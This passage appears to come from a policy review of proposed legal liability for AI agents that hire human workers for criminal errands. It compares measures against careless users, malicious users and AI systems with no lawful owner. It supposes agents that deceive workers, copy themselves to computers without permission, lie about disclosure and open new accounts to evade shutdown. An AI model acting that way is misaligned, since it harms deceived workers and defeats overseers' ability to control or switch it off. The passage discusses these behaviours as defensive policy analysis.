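| User | Strict liability for commonly known risks, like the keeper of a dangerous animal, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing safeguards | An agent may give no warning before it first misbehaves, and researchers bypass safeguards for good reasons |
| Worker | A duty to take reasonable care when working for AI agents, and strict liability for commonly known risks | A lawful-looking errand may give the worker nothing to check |
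| Developer | Judging a company by its systems as a whole, and strict liability for harm to society on a large scale | Developers cannot yet prevent every misuse |

He rejects punishing the AI itself, since somebody could simply start another copy.

The proposal to hold workers strictly liable is the hardest to defend. Strict liability applies whatever a person knew or intended, so a court could convict a worker whom the AI had deceived. Krook argues for it in his introduction and conclusion, but his discussion of workers supports only a duty of care, which is milder. His example is a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money without asking why, and that is much easier to condemn than collecting a parcel.

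Strict liability would also do little to raise the price of hiring unwitting workers. If one innocent-looking errand in 100,000 led to a conviction as bad for the worker as losing $50,000, a well-informed worker would want only 50 cents more per errand. Strict liability would also give a worker who became suspicious halfway through an errand a strong reason not to call the police. Protecting workers who report promptly would reduce this problem.

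Liability for users makes more sense, because a user can limit what an agent does. Someone who could be held liable for an agent's crimes has a reason to cap its spending, read its messages and require approval before it hires anybody. Some of these checks would slow down useful agents, but they could stop unwanted recruitment before a worker is involved.

### When the AI has no lawful owner

An AI system could end up with no lawful owner if it copied itself to computers without permission, or if its user abandoned it while it still had money. This differs from cases where a user fails to supervise an agent or uses it for crime.

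| Measure | Careless user | Malicious user | AI with no lawful owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income support and jobs | Modest effect | Modest effect | Modest effect |
| Identity checks on hirers | Works well | Works unless the user has a false identity | Works unless someone lends the AI an identity |
| Built-in disclosure | Works if the agent follows it | Weak, since the user may remove it | Weak, since the AI may lie |
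| Screening of tasks | Catches obvious problems | Catches crude abuse | Catches crude abuse |
| Payment checks | Little effect | Useful | Useful if helpers need cash |
| Warnings and rewards | Useful if workers notice a problem | Useful if workers notice a problem | Useful if workers notice a problem |
| Liability for users | Works well | Works if the police find the user | No effect once there is no user |
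| Liability for developers | Encourages safer products | Encourages stronger safeguards | Helps mainly by preventing escape |

The assessments here are judgements, since nobody has tested the measures against an AI recruiter. Liability and disclosure rules depend on a person or company that wants to obey the law or fears punishment. If an AI system has no lawful owner, most of the remaining measures act on the workers, marketplaces and exchanges it needs. These measures would also work against Russian intelligence or a criminal gang, which makes them easier to justify if AI recruitment never becomes common.

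Reports help only if somebody can act on them. A marketplace can close an account, but an AI system with money could open another in someone else's name. To stop the system, investigators would have to trace its messages and payments to the computers it runs on and get the companies that own those computers to switch it off.
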